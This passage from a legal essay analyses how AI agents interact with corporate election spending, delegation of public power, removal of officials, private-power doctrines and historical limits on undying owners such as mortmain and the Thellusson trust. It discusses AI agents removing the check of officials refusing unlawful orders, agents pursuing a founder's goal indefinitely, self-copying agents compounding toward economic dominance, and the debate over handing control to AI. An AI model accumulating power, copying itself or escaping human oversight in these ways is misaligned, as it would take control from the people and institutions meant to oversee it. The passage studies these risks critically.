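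A forbidden payment is void, and nobody can ratify it. The company also loses limited liability and its other legal privileges under Montana law until it has given up all the money it spent and promised to comply. These consequences do not depend on what anyone intended or knew. If the parts dealer were a Montana company, its shareholders could lose their protection from its debts because of a payment that no human had considered. Shareholders of a Delaware company would keep that protection, because the initiative does not affect privileges under other states' laws.

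The initiative would not apply to an agent that spent a human deployer's own money, because the deployer is exempt. An AIC would be an artificial person, so it could not spend any money on Montana's elections.

On 3 November 2026 Montana's voters approved the initiative by 65% to 34%. Mabie reported that opponents sued in federal court that night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. The plaintiffs include two think tanks and the state Republican Party. The party is not a corporation, but it argues that it benefits from corporations' spending (Winger, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the court blocks it. Attorney General Austin Knudsen, whose job includes enforcing the initiative, will not defend its constitutionality because he thinks it infringes free speech (O'Neil, *Knudsen won’t defend I-194’s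 constitutionality*, 2026).

Hawaii had passed a similar law first. The governor signed it on 14 May, and it takes effect in July 2027, according to Kelleher (2026), in *New Hawaii law targets corporate influence in politics after Citizens United ruling*. The state's attorney general had warned legislators that it was probably unconstitutional, according to the law firm Holtzman Vogel's *Hawaii Governor Signs First-of-Its-Kind Legislation to Circumvent Citizens United; Legal Challenges Expected*. A local think tank sued in June, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce announced a second lawsuit in September in *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026). As of 13 November, the judge hearing both cases had not decided whether to block the law, according to Wing (2026), in *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*, a page run by supporters of the law.

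According to Mabie, Moore argues that no case has required a state to give corporations the capacity to spend in politics. That may be literally true, but *Citizens United* rejected a very similar claim, holding that a state cannot demand that corporations give up free speech rights in return for advantages such as limited liability. Holtzman Vogel makes the related point that a corporation's powers cannot be separated from the rights of the people who make it up, especially when the state removes a power to stop them from speaking.

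Montana lost a different form of this argument in 2012, when the US Supreme Court struck down the state's century-old ban on corporate election spending without hearing oral argument. The new laws will probably fail too. The Court has just overruled its own precedent to remove limits on party spending, so it is unlikely to let states undo *Citizens United* by rewriting a definition.

The theory has a better chance if a state applies it only to companies that AI agents manage. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court let Congress deny a tax benefit to charities that lobbied heavily, partly because they could lobby through a separate organisation. Delaware could likewise leave political spending out of an AIC's powers while the company that owns the AIC stayed free to spend its own money. Humans could still say whatever they wanted, and the AIC would lose only the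 ability to spend on politics without them, though a court might still regard that limit as a condition on speech.

### The parts dealer's $5 million

Whether the dealer's spending is lawful depends mainly on where the money went. If the agent gave any of it to a candidate for Congress, the dealer broke the law, because corporations may not contribute to federal candidates. *NRSC v. FEC* freed parties to spend but left the ban on corporate contributions in place. Advertisements that the agent planned with a campaign also count as contributions.

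The spending is lawful if the agent bought its own advertisements or gave the money to a super PAC, provided that the dealer reports its advertisements, has no federal contract and let no foreign national take part in the decision. Routing the money through the 40 subsidiaries to hide its source would probably be illegal. In the UK, the dealer would have broken the spending cap, and it would also have broken company law unless its shareholders had approved the spending.

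The lawful version still has a weak claim to legitimacy if the agent decided on its own to enter politics. The usual defence of corporate spending is that citizens are speaking together through their company. At the parts dealer, the shareholders did not know about the advertisements, the directors did not choose the candidate, and the agent was only looking for a good return on $5 million. American law allows this because nobody bribed an official. Disclosure would show voters that a parts dealer wanted the senator to lose, but they would have no way of learning that the agent alone had made that decision.

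## Public power: who may hold it and who can take it back

Election spending buys at most some influence over the people who hold office. In the fifth stage of the story, the parts dealer takes over part of an office's work when a county hires it to run purchasing. Its agent helps decide which businesses receive public money.

A garage that dislikes the dealer's prices can switch dealers more easily than it can move to another county, so constitutions attach more conditions to public power than antitrust or company law attaches to private power. A law must confer the power, and different institutions must share it. Officials must usually give reasons that a court can review, and somebody must be able to remove them from office.

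### Authority to act

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). Judges now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts a president's acts by what Congress has said about them:

1. If Congress has authorised the act, the president's power is at its greatest, because he has Congress's power as well as his own.
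2. If Congress has said nothing, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the answer depends on the circumstances.
3. If the act conflicts with what Congress wants, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, partly because Congress had considered allowing such seizures in 1947 and decided against it.

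An AI agent has no public authority of its own, so a court would examine the official's authority to use it. Suppose a statute requires the Secretary of Labor to decide claims for compensation, and the Secretary lets an agent decide them. If Congress meant a human to decide, the arrangement conflicts with the statute, however accurate the agent is. Officials may delegate some of their work, but in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that an agency needs Congress's permission to delegate decisions to outsiders. An agent looks a little like staff if the department runs and controls it, but more like an outsider if a contractor can alter it overnight.

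The Constitution's Appointments Clause also controls who may use federal power. The president appoints the most senior officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the president alone, a department head or a court appoint "inferior" ones. Someone is an officer if they hold a continuing position and exercise "significant authority" under federal law. The agency judge in *Lucia* met this test because he took testimony, ruled on evidence and issued decisions that could become final.

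An agent could do all of that work, but it could not hold the office, partly because the Constitution requires officers to take an oath. A court would probably treat the agent as equipment and look for the human officer who made the decision. If no human officer made it, the decision could be challenged on the same ground as the one in *Lucia*.

### Delegation to private parties

Nondelegation is the set of constitutional limits on handing public power to others. A 1935 law let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners agree on wages and hours that would bind every other producer in their district. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the law gave power to private businesses whose interests often conflicted with those of the businesses they would regulate.

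Four years later the Court upheld a revised scheme in which coal producers only proposed prices and a public commission could reject or change them. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied similar reasoning to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private company estimates each quarter how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set what phone companies must pay. The Court upheld this by six votes to three because the company only advises and the FCC makes the final decision. Yet the figures take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days, and a lower court was troubled that the FCC hardly ever changed them.

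An agency could copy this design by having a contractor's AI agent make proposals and counting the agency's silence as approval. *Consumers' Research* gives some support to this, but the company in the case mostly does arithmetic under detailed rules. An agent that chose which taxpayers to investigate would have far more discretion, and the agency's silence would be poor evidence that an official had exercised any discretion.

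### Removal after Trump v. Slaughter

From 1935 until June 2026, Congress could protect the members of many regulatory commissions from dismissal. The president could remove a Federal Trade Commissioner, for example, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissals 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent. The Court reasoned that the president must be able to remove his subordinates at will because the Constitution gives executive power to him alone and he answers to voters for how they use it.

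Dozens of agencies have similar protections, which the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes as now on "precarious legal footing". The Federal Reserve is an exception, though accounts of its case, *Trump v. Cook*, differ. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes a narrow ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case.

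*Slaughter* also left open whether the president may directly remove officials whom agency heads appoint. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and mentioned no exception for civil servants.

The decision probably prevents Congress from making an executive agency's AI agent independent of the president. For example, Congress probably could not create an AI inspector to enforce safety law and forbid the president to change its instructions. If the president must be able to dismiss a commissioner who enforces the law, he must presumably be able to control software that does so.

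An agent fits the Court's idea of accountability better than a commissioner does, because an official can switch it off in seconds and it will not sue for reinstatement. But this makes the agent accountable only to the people above it, so the removal power does not protect the public if the president is misusing the agent.

Congress could respond by taking powers back from the agencies. Justice Gorsuch warned that this might require a veto-proof majority, since presidents rarely give up power willingly. The Congressional Research Service also suggests quorum rules, which stop a commission from acting with too few members. A quorum of humans would prevent one loyal official and many AI agents from running a commission by themselves.

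### When a signature amounts to supervision

An AI agent at a benefits office might summarise the medical records in a disability claim for an official who then decides, draft a refusal for the official to sign, or send the refusal itself. The summary is plainly advice, while sending the refusal is plainly a decision. Leaving a decision to software can go badly wrong. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software called MiDAS accuse people of fraud, and a state review of about 22,000 accusations made without human involvement found that 93% were wrong.

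The draft refusal is harder to classify, because an official may sign it after judging the case herself or may only click to approve it. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock traders complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their fees without considering the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", although assistants could sift the evidence for him. When the case came back in 1941, the Court held that judges should not question a secretary about how he had reached his decision. American law therefore requires officials to consider the case, but courts seldom allow anyone to check whether they did.

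*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) requires even less of a supervisor. The Court held that the head of the Patent Office must have the power to review decisions by the office's judges but need not review every one. Those judges, however, were people the government had appointed to decide cases. If an AI agent wrote a decision and nobody reviewed it, no officer would have considered the case.

European data protection law gives more weight to what the reviewer does. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect someone. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the European Court of Justice held that a company producing credit scores can itself be making such a decision if lenders "draw strongly" on the score, even when a human at the lender is involved.

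The time spent on each decision is often the simplest evidence of whether anyone reviewed the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An official who signs 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is still not enough to read a medical file.

A signature amounts to real supervision if the official can refuse without being punished, sees the evidence as well as the agent's summary, has the time and knowledge to disagree, and catches errors in practice. An agency could test whether officials catch errors by adding 100 recommendations that it knows are wrong to the ones they review. If officials approve 90 of them, their signatures offer little protection.

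Written reasons won't settle the matter either, because they may not be the real ones. American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, and in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census as "contrived". An AI agent's stated reasons may also differ from its real ones, but a court could order the agent to be run again with one disputed fact changed, which it can't do with a human official.

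### Pintarich and the letter nobody decided to send

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a computer-generated letter that stated a decision no official had made. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest, which he asked it to waive. An official typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, a figure that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him he still owed most of the interest. The official had never read the letter and had not decided whether to waive anything.

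All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled for the tax office. In their view, a decision requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it, and here nobody had reached a conclusion. They accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare.

Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that the "legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static", because departments already used automated systems to decide in bulk. He would have asked whether the official's conduct was within the agency's normal practice and whether people outside the agency would understand the result as a decision. Without this test, an agency could disown a letter because of an official's thoughts, which the recipient could not have known. The High Court refused to hear a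 further appeal (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

The case involved a template and a careless official, not an AI agent, and the majority accepted that its description of a decision might not suit every legal question. Some Australian statutes expressly treat a computer's decision as the agency's. Without such a statute, the majority's rule would have odd results for agents. If an agent granted a builder a permit, the builder could lose it because no human had considered the application. If an agent refused someone a benefit, she could argue that nobody had decided her claim yet.

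Kerr has the better argument about letters like this one. The agency knows whether anyone considered the case and can improve its procedures, while the taxpayer sees only the letter. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt* put the risk of a chatbot's mistake on the airline for a similar reason, and a government should not be able to avoid responsibility more easily than an airline. But treating an agent's output as a decision should not make it lawful. If an agent wrongly refuses someone, that person should be able to challenge the refusal, including on the ground that a human had to make the decision.

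### Private power and the state action rule

Most of the US Constitution's limits bind only governments. Under the state action rule, a person who claims a violation of her constitutional rights must normally show that the government was responsible. A public university needs a very good reason to expel a student for her opinions, but a private website can usually delete her account for them.

*Marsh v. Alabama* (1946) is the best-known exception. A shipbuilding company owned the whole town of Chickasaw, Alabama, including its streets and shops. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature on the pavement without the company's permission, and the state convicted her of trespass. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the town worked like any other, and people who live in a company town need free speech as much as anyone else.

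Later courts kept the exception narrow. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Court let a private electricity company with a state-approved monopoly cut off a customer without the hearing that a government would have owed her. *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) concerned a private non-profit that New York City had chosen to run public television channels. The non-profit suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it. The Court ruled five to four that the First Amendment did not bind the non-profit, because a private body counts as the government on this ground only if it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed. Running an election and running a company town qualify, but very few other functions do.

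An AI agent that runs an online marketplace would therefore not be bound by constitutional limits, even if it handled 90% of a country's online sales and could ruin a seller by removing her. Under *Halleck*, the seller would have no constitutional right to a hearing or an explanation. She would have to rely on her contract, antitrust law or a statute. An agent running a private water company would probably not be bound either, because of *Metropolitan Edison*. An agent that managed a privately owned town, including its streets and police, would be bound because the Constitution would apply to the town's owner, as it did to the shipbuilding company.

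This test depends on history, so it works poorly for new kinds of power. No government has traditionally run a marketplace for software agents, even if people come to depend on one. European law covers more of the problem. In 2018 Germany's Constitutional Court held that a football club needed an objective reason to ban a fan from stadiums and ordinarily had to give the fan a chance to respond. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to explain why they remove content or suspend accounts, and bars them from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means. Legislatures can impose such duties on private companies without treating them as governments.

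### Officials who refuse

Constitutional limits also depend on people refusing to carry out unlawful orders. In October 1973 President Nixon told Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The third official in line dismissed Cox, but the refusals showed the public what Nixon was doing, and he resigned ten months later.

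AI agents could remove this check. Suppose an unlawful order needs ten officials to carry it out, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If ten copies of one model do the work and all respond the same way, the chance is only 20%. Replacing a reluctant agent may also take only a new prompt. After *Slaughter* a president can replace a reluctant commissioner more easily, but he still needs to find a willing person and often needs the Senate's consent.

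Developers could train agents to refuse unlawful orders, and an agent that refused 99% of the time would be a better check than ten officials who fear for their pensions. But the check would depend on who controls the agent, because a government that can retrain the model or switch to a more obedient one can end the refusals without anyone resigning in public.

Some orders are also hard to judge. Three of the nine justices in *Youngstown* thought Truman's seizure was lawful. An agent that blocked every order it considered unlawful would be overruling elected officials on questions that belong to courts. It would be safer for agents to refuse plainly unlawful orders, pass doubtful ones to a human who can refuse them, and keep a record that the agency cannot delete. Governments should keep enough people in jobs that involve force, such as making arrests, that their refusal would matter.

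Citizens' refusal to obey also matters. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that agents able to detect and punish every minor offence could end civil disobedience, which has often helped to change unjust laws. Police officers and inspectors have always ignored some offences, partly because they lacked time.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should ever hand such decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than humans. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, transfer authority to these systems. Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational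 or even unethical. They compare this transfer to letting a self-driving car drive because it is safer.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. Mills also reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke in February of wanting to "turn it over" to AI where lives or safety are at stake, though he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases.

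Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that gains in efficiency or security could never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposed letting AI govern but had mixed views on letting it do tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with his criticism of the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its report.

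Publicly, the executives all say that people should govern, so they agree more than the headlines imply. The case for a handover comes from Mills's unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how many people at Anthropic hold that view or in what form. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described something less deliberate in an October lecture. He thinks much of the industry expects AI to take increasing control of governments and companies, and he urged his audience to reject this "silent consensus". "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", he said (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)).

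The comparison with self-driving cars fails for government. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, but people disagree about what a government should aim for, and they settle the question by voting. Passengers can also get out of a car more easily than citizens can leave a government's control. Constitutional law reflects these differences. Whether public power is legitimate depends on who conferred it and who can withdraw it, so Truman could not have won *Youngstown* by proving that he would run the steel mills well.

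Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task makes sense at the extremes, but much of what governments do falls between them. Assessing a disability claim, for example, is a task with a beginning and an end, but it also exercises public power over the claimant. A government could automate thousands of such tasks one at a time without ever deciding to hand over public power.

### Separating powers among agents

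Some researchers would divide power among the agents themselves. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects that in most systems, one agent plans a job, carries it out and judges the result. He proposes three branches for each job:

1. A legislative branch sets the goal and the limits, and records them in contracts that software enforces.
2. An executive branch does the work in a secure computing environment and cannot change the limits.
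3. A judicial branch checks the result before anyone can use it or the agent can do anything irreversible. It passes disputes to a body that makes its decisions through a blockchain.

Accountants have for centuries followed a similar rule that the clerk who approves a payment should not also send it. Holding back irreversible acts until another agent has checked them is a good idea regardless of the merits of blockchains. But Ruan illustrates the system with a design for cross-border payments, not with results from a running government or business, and he works for a foundation whose digital token would support the system. He also concedes that the design needs more theory before its decisions can count as legitimate.

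The branches may be less independent than they look. Kolt points out that the agents writing, interpreting and enforcing rules may all be built on a handful of models, and so have the same values and blind spots. An agent might also help write the rules that govern it. Kolt's example is that several of Anthropic's Claude models contributed text to the document that guides Claude's behaviour.

Separation of powers among human officials depends on their independence as well as a division of tasks. Senators and judges gain office by different routes, and a president cannot dismiss either. If one company can reprogram three agents, it controls all of them, even if they run on different models. To protect the public, different institutions would have to control the agents, with a court controlling its own agent and a legislature controlling its own.

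Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, apply the division of power to society as a whole. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor beside people, the state and enterprises, and want each of the four to check the others. They say this describes what AI systems do and does not make them persons. The idea helps explain how an AI system can shape decisions in many institutions at once. But the other three actors can already bear legal responsibility and an AI system cannot, so treating it as a separate centre of power could let its developer or deployer shift blame to it.

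### The parts dealer and the county

The Appointments Clause, *Youngstown* and *Slaughter* concern federal power, so they do not apply to the county. The county needs authority under state law to hire a purchasing contractor, and many states grant it. State courts have their own nondelegation rules, some of them strict. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation of cotton growers charge other growers for pest control. The court asked, among other things, whether a public body meaningfully reviewed the foundation's acts and whether the foundation had a financial interest in them.

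The dealer has a financial interest because it sells parts. If the county needs brake pads for its buses, the dealer's agent would choose between its owner and its owner's rivals, after reading the rivals' bids. This is the problem in *Carter Coal*, and it resembles *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), in which the Supreme Court agreed that a board of independent optometrists could not fairly judge competitors whose business its members stood to gain. The county should bar the dealer from bidding for anything its agent helps buy, and should keep rivals' bids away from the dealer's sales business.

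The dealer would also lose some of the freedom private companies have. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a private doctor hired by a state to treat prisoners was acting for the state. A court could well say the same of the dealer when the dealer awards county contracts. If the agent dropped a garage because its owner had criticised the county's leaders, the owner could then sue for a violation of her free speech rights. She would have no such claim if the dealer had merely refused to sell her parts.

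Once the conflict of interest is removed, the agent may advise the county on prices and suppliers. It may also recommend winners if a county official sees the competing bids, has time to read them and sometimes disagrees. If the agent awards the contracts itself, or the official signs whatever it proposes, the arrangement is not legitimate, even if state law permits it. Losing bidders would have no official to persuade, and voters could blame only the board that signed the original contract.

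The board must also be able to end that contract, and a clause allowing cancellation at 30 days' notice may not be enough. If the county has dismissed its own buyers and the dealer holds all the records, the board may be unable to buy fuel for its ambulances without the agent it wants to remove.

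## Limits on power however fairly it was gained

If a company wins its customers fairly, reports its shareholdings and bribes nobody, most laws will not limit how powerful it becomes. A few rules, like the limit on presidential terms, restrict power without a finding that anyone did wrong. Some of the oldest apply to owners that do not die, and others stop people who hold one kind of power from using it to gain another.

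### Owners that do not die

The Statute of Mortmain of 1279 forbade religious houses in England to acquire more land, however honestly they came by it. It protected payments that lords received when a landholder died. The heir had to pay to take over the land, and if the heir was a child, the lord kept the profits until he grew up. A monastery didn't die or leave heirs, so a lord whose tenant gave land to one lost these payments for good. Lawyers called such ownership mortmain, from the French for "dead hand". Kings soon began selling exemptions, which made the limit more like a tax. Parliament abolished the last of the mortmain laws in 1960.

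The rule against perpetuities limits how long after death people can control their property. English judges developed it from the 1680s onwards. An owner may leave property to someone who does not exist yet, but it must be certain from the start that the gift will take effect, if it ever does, within 21 years of the death of somebody already alive. Under the original rule, a woman could not leave her farm to "the first of my descendants to become a doctor", because that might not happen for 300 years.

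Peter Thellusson, one of the richest merchant bankers in England, wrote a will that obeyed this rule but still alarmed Parliament. When he died in 1797, he left his family some legacies and put about £600,000 in a trust. According to the Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010), the trustees had to reinvest all the income in land until Thellusson's three sons and the six grandsons already born or conceived had all died. The eldest male descendants of the three sons would then divide the fortune.

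One forecast put the value of Thellusson's trust at more than £19 million after 70 years at 5% interest. His family sued to break the trust and lost, because he had broken no rule. Parliament made a new rule in the Accumulations Act 1800, which limited how long a trust could keep adding its income to its capital, for instance to 21 years after the giver's death. Lord Hawkesbury, who supported the Act, feared that one person might hold too much property, "to the danger and injury of the State".

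The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own will, but his estate never grew as large as feared. The last of the nine died in 1856, and three years later the estate was worth little more than half a million pounds. The lawsuits over it produced more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000. The forecast was based on every penny being reinvested for decades without waste. The trustees and lawyers did not manage this, but an AI agent might.

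England abolished the limit on accumulation in 2009 except for charitable trusts, and Scotland legislated in 2024 to do the same, according to the encyclopedia article *Thellusson v Woodford*. The Scottish Law Commission had doubted that large landed estates still brought the political power that worried Parliament in 1800. It was more concerned about "dead hand" control, in which a past owner decides what later generations may do with property in circumstances she could not foresee. Several American states, including Delaware and South Dakota, now let many trusts last for ever, largely to attract trust business.

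AI agents could revive this problem, because an instruction can outlast the person who gave it. Suppose a founder uses Shawn Bayern's scheme to commit a company to do whatever an agent decides, tells the agent to maximise profit, and then dies. Human trustees grow old and their successors bring new opinions, but the agent might pursue the same goal indefinitely. Stead and Hobbs observe that a leader's death has often brought change, and that values built into AI systems could persist without such a break. The rule against perpetuities would not help, because it covers gifts that take effect later, and the company already owns its property.

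### What a century of growth brings

The arithmetic behind the panic over Thellusson's will is simple. If an owner reinvests everything at 5% a year for a century, $1 million becomes

$1 million × 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ $131.5 million

Families seldom achieve this, partly because they divide the money among heirs, which an owner that never dies doesn't have to do. If each generation lasts 25 years and leaves everything to two children, 16 heirs will have about $8.2 million each at the end, even if nobody in the family ever paid tax or spent any of the money.

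Immortality alone is still a slow way to gain power, because power depends on the owner's share of the economy, and the economy grows too. At 3% a year, the economy would be 19 times as large after a century, so the owner's share would rise only about sevenfold. An owner who started with a millionth of the economy would need roughly 600 years to own a tenth of it.

Copying could make it much faster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system can be copied for the cost of the computing resources. Suppose each copy of an agent costs $10,000 a year to run and brings in $12,000. If the agent spends all its income on more copies, its money grows by 20% a year and goes from a millionth of the economy to a tenth in about 75 years.

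That calculation assumes that the ten-thousandth copy earns as much as the first. It would probably earn less, because copies of a parts dealer compete for the same garages, and other people can copy their agents too. All 15 businesses that Andon Labs' agents ran with real money lost some of it, and copying a business that loses money increases the losses. But the example shows why a regulator should watch the growth rate more closely than the lifespan.

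Copying also lets an agent get around any limit that applies to each owner separately. Under a cap of $2 million per company, an agent could still control $80 million by forming 40 companies. A cap on size needs a second rule about who may control several companies, and American states once had both rules.

### Caps in early company charters

In 1931 Florida began charging shops a licence fee that rose with the number of shops in a chain. The Supreme Court, in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), struck down the part that charged more when a chain operated in several counties. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. A state did not have to let corporations do local business at all, he argued, so it could make large ones pay for the privilege. His opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, recalls how severely states had once restricted corporations:

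- **Capital.** New York allowed a business corporation at most $2 million until 1881 and $5 million until 1890. Massachusetts at first allowed some kinds of business only $5,000.
- **Lifetime.** Until about 1875, states generally chartered corporations for 20, 30 or 50 years.
- **Shareholding.** A corporation normally had no power to hold shares in another, so one that had reached its capital limit could not keep growing through subsidiaries.

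Legislators feared monopoly and the power of employers over workers. They also feared that corporations, with their "perpetual life", would bring back the evils of mortmain.

The limits disappeared because companies could choose where to incorporate. Starting in 1888, New Jersey gave corporations a general power to hold one another's shares, and in 1892 it let them do all their business in other states. That year New York's governor approved a special charter for General Electric because the company would otherwise have gone to New Jersey. By 1904 the seven largest industrial combinations in the country, with more than $2.5 billion of capital, were all incorporated in New Jersey. Other states joined what Brandeis called a race "not of diligence but of laxity", loosening their own limits to keep some of the revenue and control.

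The caps were hard to set because some businesses, such as steelworks, need far more capital than others, and legislatures had to keep changing the figures. Michigan's cap rose from $100,000 to $50 million before the state abandoned it in 1921. A cap that is too low prevents useful businesses from forming, but raising it whenever a large company reaches it defeats its purpose.

Delaware's draft on AI-run companies would again require a stated purpose, but it sets a minimum on capital to protect creditors, whereas the old charters set a maximum to protect everyone else. If Delaware added a maximum, the owners of a successful AI-run company could move it to a state without one, as happened with New York's companies.

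### Walzer's separate spheres

Brandeis thought that large corporations were "sometimes able to dominate the state". A legislature that shared this worry could let companies grow and stop them only from turning wealth into political power. The American philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known argument for this approach in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A society distributes many kinds of goods, including money, public office, education and medical care.
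2. Different goods call for different reasons. Medical care should go to the sick, office to people who qualify for it or win elections, and a sports car to whoever will pay.
3. Inequality in one good can be fair. A shopkeeper who pleases customers may become rich.
4. Injustice arises when people who have one good can use it to command others to which they have no claim.
5. A society should therefore block certain exchanges, such as the sale of votes and verdicts, rather than give everyone the same amount of money.

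Walzer called the result "complex equality". Knoll (2019), in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, reads it as a theory of freedom, in which citizens are equal because nobody has the means to dominate them. Walzer described such a society as one with "no more bowing and scraping, fawning and toadying".

His argument explains how power can be legitimate in one area and illegitimate in another. Garages that chose the parts dealer for its fast quotes gave it a good claim to their business, but they weren't expressing an opinion about who should sit in the Senate.

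It is hard to decide which exchanges to block. Walzer relied on a society's shared understanding of each good. Nearly everyone agrees that money should not buy a judge, but people often disagree about what else it may properly buy. In *Money and Complex Equality*, Waldron (1995) objects that Walzer misdescribes money and puts too much weight on whether a good may be exchanged for it, and he looks for other explanations of why some sales are wrong. The criticism matters especially for elections, because the Supreme Court treats paying for a political advertisement as speech, while Walzer would treat much of this spending as a purchase of influence.

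### Banks, newspapers and television

Legislatures have created some of these barriers without first working out a theory. When Parliament created the Bank of England in 1694, it barred the Bank from trading in goods so that merchants would not have to compete with such a well-funded company. In the United States, the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, as later amended, generally prevents a company that controls a bank from running a commercial business. Owning 25% of a bank's voting shares counts as control, and a smaller stake can count too.

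A bank that owned the parts dealer could refuse loans to the dealer's rivals. It could also prop up the dealer with government-insured deposits. Regulators do not have to show that any particular bank would do either. The separation might keep out a retailer that would offer cheaper banking than the banks do, and it has gaps. Walmart tried to use one in 2005 by applying to open a special kind of bank in Utah, but withdrew its application two years later after fierce opposition. The UK and the EU have no general separation and instead vet anyone who wants a large stake in a bank.

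An AI agent might manage both a bank and a parts dealer with different owners. The American rule also covers a company with a "controlling influence" over a bank's management, but it is unclear whether supplying the agent would count as such influence. If it did not, the same agent could make decisions for both businesses while they remained legally separate.

Media rules protect a different kind of independence. In 1975 the FCC barred companies from acquiring both a daily newspaper and a broadcasting station in the same area. The Supreme Court upheld the rule three years later because separate owners were likely to offer more varied views, even though the FCC had not shown that joint owners generally behaved badly. The FCC dropped the rule in 2017 because people had many other sources of news, and the Court upheld that decision in 2021.

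Congress also decided in 2004 that no company's television stations should reach more than 39% of American households. For years the FCC counted only half of the households reached by UHF channels, which once had weak signals, so a company that owned only UHF stations could reach 78% of households and stay within the cap. Counting rules like this can also miss new technology, such as a personal AI agent that chose the news for 50 million people, because it would need no broadcasting licence or newspaper.

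### The right to lobby for a monopoly

Antitrust law largely leaves companies free to use politics against their competitors. In the 1950s, Pennsylvania's railroads hired a publicity firm to turn the public against truck companies, often through groups that appeared to be independent. The governor vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks, and the truckers sued. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the railroads, holding that the Sherman Act does not forbid companies to seek a law, even if their only aim is to destroy their competitors.

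*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to lobbying executive officials. A small mining company complained that large coal companies and the miners' union had persuaded the labour secretary to set a minimum wage that small mines could not afford. Lawyers call the protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

The Court had good reasons. The Constitution protects the right to petition the government, and officials need to hear from the businesses that a law would affect. If the law harms competition, voters can punish the legislators who chose to pass it. That last reason is weaker when the company that asked for the law also paid for advertisements that helped elect those legislators.

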